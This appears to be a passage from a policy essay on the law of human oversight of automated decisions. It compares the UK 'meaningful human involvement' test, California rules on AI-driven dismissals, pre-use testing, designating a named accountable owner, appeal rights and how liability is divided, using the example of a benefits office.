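Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as based solely on automated processing if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The regulator's guidance had already said that rubber-stamp approval by a person did not take a decision outside the old rules, and the Act put a test of meaningful involvement into statute.

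The employee who confirms everything in forty seconds would almost certainly fail this test. But the consequence is mild, because the same Act removed most of the general ban on fully automated decisions and kept strict limits mainly for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British benefits office could therefore let its program refuse most claims on its own, as long as the office told claimants about the decisions, let them put their case and contest the result, and arranged for a person to intervene if they asked.

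This encourages more honesty than rewarding an office for adding a signature, because the office gains nothing from a reviewer who does not review. To avoid the safeguards, the office might still falsely claim that her involvement was meaningful, and claimants would struggle to disprove this without the log. If the data protection regulator found out, it could fine the organisation up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the employee would pay none of it.

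The test also applies only to the original decision. A claimant who asks for a person to intervene may get another employee who also has forty seconds for the case, and the Act does not explicitly require this later intervention to be meaningful.

### California and the software that fires people

In September 2026 California banned employers from leaving decisions to fire workers to AI alone. When a manager reads a program's list of low performers and signs ten dismissal letters, the employer has complied if "alone" means that nobody else was involved, but not if courts read the word the way British law reads "solely". Either way, the rule concerns how an employer makes its decisions, so a dismissed worker would have a complaint against the employer rather than the manager.

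California's privacy regulator has written a much clearer standard, which the larger businesses it regulates must meet from January 2027. It covers important decisions about people, including dismissals. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The manager with ten letters would not count as involved if she looked only at the list. Her company would then owe workers notice and an explanation, and usually a way to opt out or to appeal to a person.

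Legislators could also specify what a reviewer must do. A bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025 would have required a human reviewer to gather other evidence, such as the worker's personnel file or her manager's evaluations, when an employer relied mainly on software to dismiss somebody. Newsom thought the bill's restrictions were too broad. But collecting evidence leaves records that an inspector can check, whereas whether a review was "meaningful" depends on what the reviewer was thinking.

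### Proof before use

Green wants agencies to justify a program before they use it. An agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would rule out police facial recognition, however accurate it became. The agency would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the program is. A reliable program could largely decide alone where little discretion is needed, and people should decide alone where the program is unreliable and discretion matters. In other cases, the agency would use the program only if tests showed that it improved its staff's decisions.

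He suggests testing people together with the program, first with volunteers in a laboratory, who are cheap and quick to recruit, and then with the staff who would use it. The agency would publish the results and need approval from an elected body or through public consultation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar requirement that city departments get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

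A test on a few hundred old claims would probably have shown at the start that the benefits office's program confuses people with the same name. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it and to describe how they will oversee it, but they do not have to show that the oversight works.

A trial like Amsterdam's of Smart Check might cost more than a small town could afford. A more serious objection is that existing practice isn't tested. If caseworkers wrongly refuse more people than the program would, each month of trials harms claimants. Green replies that rejecting a program need not mean leaving things as they are. A better answer is to test the staff in the same trial, as Amsterdam did.

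Democratic approval is the weaker half of the proposal. Dutch politicians wanted the tough fraud rules that ruined families, and Australian officials gave the Cabinet a misleading document about Robodebt. An elected body can stop a bad program only if it wants to and the agency reports honestly, so someone outside the agency should check the tests.

### Regulating the whole job

Crootof and colleagues would regulate the person and the machine together, using models from industries where mistakes can kill people. American railway rules require designers of automatic train controls to warn the operator in good time, explain why the system has acted, put urgent information in the centre of the operator's view and use no more than seven colours. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with what happened. The nuclear regulator relies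 on 563 pages of guidance about control rooms. The medical regulator gives manufacturers more general advice and has some of them test their devices with users.

For the benefits office, the written assumption might be that reviewers will catch eight out of ten false matches. An inspector could add known false matches to the queue each month and count how many the reviewers catch. This gives the office a reason to allow more than forty seconds per match, which a rule that only requires a reviewer does not.

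Overseers also face pressures from outside the software they use. Many American states require doctors to consult a program before they prescribe opioids. The company that produces the program's patient scores says they do not replace a doctor's judgement. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, so she has good reason to follow the score even when she thinks it is wrong. A promise from prosecutors not to charge her for overriding the score might help her, but a better display would not.

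The burden is considerable, and Crootof and colleagues accept that it won't always be justified. They also raise the best objection, which is that everyone can see whether a train has crashed, but it's much harder to measure whether a system of people and software has protected someone's dignity. Detailed rules may push an office to focus on whatever an inspector can count. That would be an improvement in the benefits office, where nobody counts wrong matches even though it's possible to, but a reviewer who scored well might still never listen to a claimant.

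### A named owner who can stop the program

The law could instead require each organisation to name a senior official who answers for an automated decision system and can switch it off. British banking has a precedent in a 2016 rule that makes banks record which senior managers are responsible for what. Regulators can punish a manager who did not take reasonable steps in her area. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and, in 2023, fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage the bank's main supplier.

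The rule fits the conditions for fair accountability, because Abarca held a senior post with real powers and the regulator had to show that he had fallen short. In the benefits office, the owner would be the director or someone close to her. The employee could report a pattern of wrong matches to that person, who could not say it was someone else's job.

Capable people may decline the post or ask for more money to take it, and a nervous owner may block useful programs, since nobody will fine her for a system she never approved. Stopping a program is also expensive. If it flags 540 claims a day and an investigator can settle ten, the office would need 54 investigators the next day, or it would have to pay everybody and recover the overpayments later. An owner whose office can afford neither cannot really stop the program, so the law would also have to require a fallback plan.

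The best objection is that the owner might become a better-paid moral crumple zone. Ministers who had counted on the program's savings could press her to keep it running and let her take the blame when it failed. To prevent this, she would need protection from dismissal and direct access to the regulator, and the organisation would have to remain liable alongside her.

### Appeals that help more than one person

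Rights of appeal let affected people challenge a decision without having to find out who was at fault. Article 86 of the AI Act will let people ask a deployer to explain the role that a high-risk system played in an important decision about them. Deployers also have to tell people that they are using such a system, which matters because people won't appeal against a system they don't know about.

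Green objects that the right takes effect only after the harm, and helps only those with the time and knowledge to use it. If an office wrongly refuses payments to 1,000 people a year and one in ten appeals, a perfect appeal system still leaves 900 without their money. He also doubts that a human reviewer will usually improve on the program, for the same reasons he doubts human oversight in general.

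The law could meet much of the first point by requiring the office to act on what it learns. If a claimant proved that the wages belonged to someone else with the same name, the office would have to search for everyone it had refused because of a shared name. Australia needed such a rule, since the department kept averaging incomes even as people won their Robodebt appeals. The office would have to pay for the search and the repayments, but it already owed the repayments.

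Claimants could also keep their benefits until the appeal was over. This would spare an eligible claimant from eviction, but some people who knew they were ineligible would appeal just to keep receiving money. The office could limit the loss by deciding appeals quickly, which would also help eligible claimants. An appeal can improve the quality of the review because it gives the reviewer the claimant's own evidence, which the employee at the screen rarely had.

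### Dividing the bill

The British asbestos cases that Chiodo and colleagues offer as a model for sharing liability also show that dividing it can leave victims undercompensated. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that each employer should pay only for its share of the exposure. Many of the employers had gone out of business, so victims of mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, stood to lose part of their compensation. Within three months Parliament reversed the ruling for that disease. A victim can now recover full compensation from any one responsible employer, which may then claim contributions from the others.

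Suppose the wrong refusal costs the claimant £3,000, and a court finds the software company two-thirds responsible and the office one-third. If each pays only its share and the company has gone bankrupt, he receives £1,000. If either can be made to pay the whole sum, the office pays him £3,000 and absorbs the company's share. The second arrangement is harsher on the office, but the office chose the supplier and could have insisted on insurance, whereas the claimant had no say.

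Sharing liability would also encourage the company to check its matching rule. But the parties would have to pay experts to argue about each party's share of liability, and for small claims this could cost more than the loss. From December 2026, the EU's new rules on defective products avoid part of that argument by making software producers liable without proof of fault. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the loss of a month's benefits.

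The reviewer could also be assigned a share of the liability, because a court might find her careless even if her review changed almost nothing. English law usually makes employers pay for their staff's negligence, so her employer would pay her share. Any law that divides liability by contribution should keep that rule. Otherwise, the person with the least control over the program could have to pay part of the damages.
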